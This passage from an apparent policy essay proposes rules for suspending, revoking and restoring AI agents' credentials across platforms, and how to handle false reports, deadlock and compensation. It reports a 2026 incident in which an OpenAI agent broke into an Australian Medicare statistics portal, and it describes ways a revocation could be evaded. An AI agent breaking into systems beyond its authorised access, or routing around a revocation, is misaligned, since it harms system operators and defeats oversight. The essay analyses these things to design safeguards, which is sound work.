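Under the matrix, the model provider can't delay for the hospital's sake. It stops the model and tells the runtime provider why. The runtime provider suspends the agent and sends the firm a list of unfinished work. The order concerns the model, so the firm's own accounts still work, and an employee can buy the remaining components by hand.

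The runtime provider may switch the agent to another model only if the authority acted because of a defect in the first model, not because of how this kind of agent behaves. Even then, a person should approve each purchase, because nobody has tested the new model on the firm's orders.

If nobody can finish the work by hand, the firm should be able to ask the authority for a short exception that covers only this order. The authority needs criteria for such requests before it issues its first order, to avoid the trouble DigiCert had with extensions.

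The model provider can challenge the order in court, but a judgment would probably come too late for the valves. The hospital has the most to lose and controls none of the agent's credentials. A firm that can still place orders without its agent protects the hospital better than any right of appeal.

### Malicious reports

A competitor could falsely tell the marketplace that the purchasing agent is placing fraudulent orders. Under the rule, the report doesn't stop the agent unless a holder decides to act on it. But a platform with a threshold of 0.5% may act on very weak evidence.

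In another constructed example, one agent in 1,000 is harmful, and the marketplace receives reports about 80% of harmful agents and 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a reported agent is harmful is

(0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.6%

The platform would stop the agent, although waiting would be better for society. If the share of harmless agents falsely reported fell to 1%, the probability that a reported agent is harmful would be about 7.4%, and stopping it would be better for society too.

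Reducing false reports may therefore do more good than telling platforms to be patient. Chan and colleagues suggest linking reports to a verified identity. They warn that AI agents will get better at writing convincing false reports, and that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents. But some honest witnesses, such as an employee reporting an employer's agent, need anonymity. A holder could investigate anonymous reports but require evidence it can check before suspending credentials for more than an hour or so.

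### Coordinated exclusion

The rule offers less protection if several platforms act together. Three marketplaces could agree to refuse every agent from a runtime provider that helps buyers compare prices. Each would act within its own domain, yet the firm would have nowhere left to send its agent. Competition law might help, but probably as slowly as it did with WhatsApp.

Exclusion can also spread without any agreement. If the marketplace tells other platforms that it has stopped the agent, they may copy the decision to be safe, and one mistake then has almost the same effect as a wrong entry in a central registry. The notice should therefore include the evidence for the decision. A platform that receives it could suspend the agent briefly, but should need its own reason to extend the suspension.

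A broad restriction isn't always anticompetitive. MSD, a drug company that IMDA uses as a case study, restricts the agents built into its vendors' software to each vendor's own systems by default, because the agents may not have been fully tested across platforms. MSD is restricting access to its own data, and it gives a security reason for doing so. The marketplaces in the example would have trouble giving a reason that didn't apply equally to their own agents.

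### Deadlock

Because no holder can lift another's stop, each can block part of the agent's work. Suppose all five issuers suspend the agent after a false alarm, and each has a 90% chance of lifting its suspension within a day. If they act independently, the chance that the agent is fully working again within a day is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Rights holders may also wait for one another. For example, the payment provider may want the runtime provider to confirm that the agent is safe, while the runtime provider won't do so without the payment provider's records. The contracts should name one company to lead the investigation, normally the runtime provider, unless its own conduct is in question.

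A time limit on suspensions, like the one for EU identity wallets, would prevent a company from keeping the agent out just by not answering its email. A suspension might lapse after two working days unless the holder renews it with evidence. The lapse should never reactivate a stolen token or override the firm's own decision to stop.

The rule should also define "restore" carefully, because a runtime provider could otherwise comply literally by leaving a void token alone and giving the agent a new one with the same permissions. The rule should forbid giving the agent another way to do what a holder has stopped it from doing on that holder's service. It would still allow the agent to buy from a different marketplace.

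If the shared quote sub-agent has been refused for making false requests, it should not be able to get around that refusal by using the authority it received from the budgeting agent. A revocation notice should therefore make clear whether the problem is the delegation or the agent's behaviour.

### Remedies for a wrongful stop

The rules on blocked cards, platform complaints and public orders give the firm only fragments of a remedy. It could ask its suppliers to agree to this procedure, whose time limits are suggestions:

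1. The holder tells the firm what it has stopped, when and on what grounds, immediately if possible and otherwise within an hour.
2. If the firm complains, a person at the holder who didn't make the original decision answers within four hours.
3. If the firm disagrees with the answer, an independent reviewer decides within two working days whether the stop may continue.
4. The reviewer decides on compensation later, so that an argument about money doesn't keep the agent out of service.

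A holder may have good reason to hide how it detected a problem, because an attacker could use the details. The holder could give the firm a general explanation for the revocation and show the evidence only to the reviewer.

The reviewer may not be independent. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Research they cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A reviewer that depends on fees from a few large platforms might be equally careless, so all the holders should share the cost, and the reviewer should publish how often it decides against each of them.

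Compensation should depend on whether the stop was reasonable when the holder made it. If the payment provider suspends a token on good evidence that later proves wrong, it should owe nothing for the first few hours. It should pay if it had no evidence or ignored the firm's answer for three days. Having to pay the full cost of every mistake could make a platform wait too long to act, as the threshold calculation showed.

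Full compensation would also weaken the firm's reasons to prepare. Chan and colleagues raise this problem for rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. Users may monitor their agents less if mistakes are easy to undo. They suggest insurance in which users pay a premium and part of each loss. Similarly, the firm could bear the first few hundred euros of any loss, which would give it a reason to keep a list of suppliers' phone numbers.

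### The duty to tell other holders

A 2026 incident in Australia shows why a holder that discovers a problem should have to tell the others. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, didn't know about the break-in.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government released in November. Dates and times are Australian:

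| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency took the portal offline | 88 |
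| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it | 92 |

The government counts 84 days between the break-in and the email, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

Revoking credentials would not have fixed this flaw because, according to OpenAI's email, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". OpenAI could stop its own agent, but only the agency could repair the portal. Until someone told the agency about the flaw, another attacker could have used it.

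After documenting the incident, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to warn the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI had found the incident while reviewing billions of training and test runs. But it didn't need to finish investigating before telling the agency that an agent had got in.

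The agency then took more than five days to act on the email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it tended to receive hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

The delay seems to have done little damage. The portal held general statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The same delay could have been far more serious for a system that held medical files.

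A duty to notify should have two stages. The operator should send a short warning within 24 hours of finding good evidence that an agent has entered another company's system. The warning should give the time, the system affected and what the operator has done to stop the agent. The operator can send the details once it has checked them. If OpenAI had sent this warning by 13 August, the agency would have heard four weeks earlier.

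The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Each holder should publish an emergency contact that staff monitor day and night, and senders should sign their messages so staff can tell them from hoaxes. A private warning should come before any public announcement, because an announcement could draw attackers to an unfixed flaw. OpenAI puts incidents that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for publication, according to Tom's Hardware. Delaying the public account is sensible as long as the affected organisation learns of the incident at once.

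Australia may turn part of this duty into law. On 10 November, the government proposed requiring companies with the most advanced AI models to report incidents promptly to a new regulator. A parliamentary committee has since called for clear deadlines, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. This would give a company less reason to stay silent while its lawyers assess the risk. Neither proposal is law yet, and a duty to report to a regulator wouldn't by itself ensure that the affected system's operator gets the warning.
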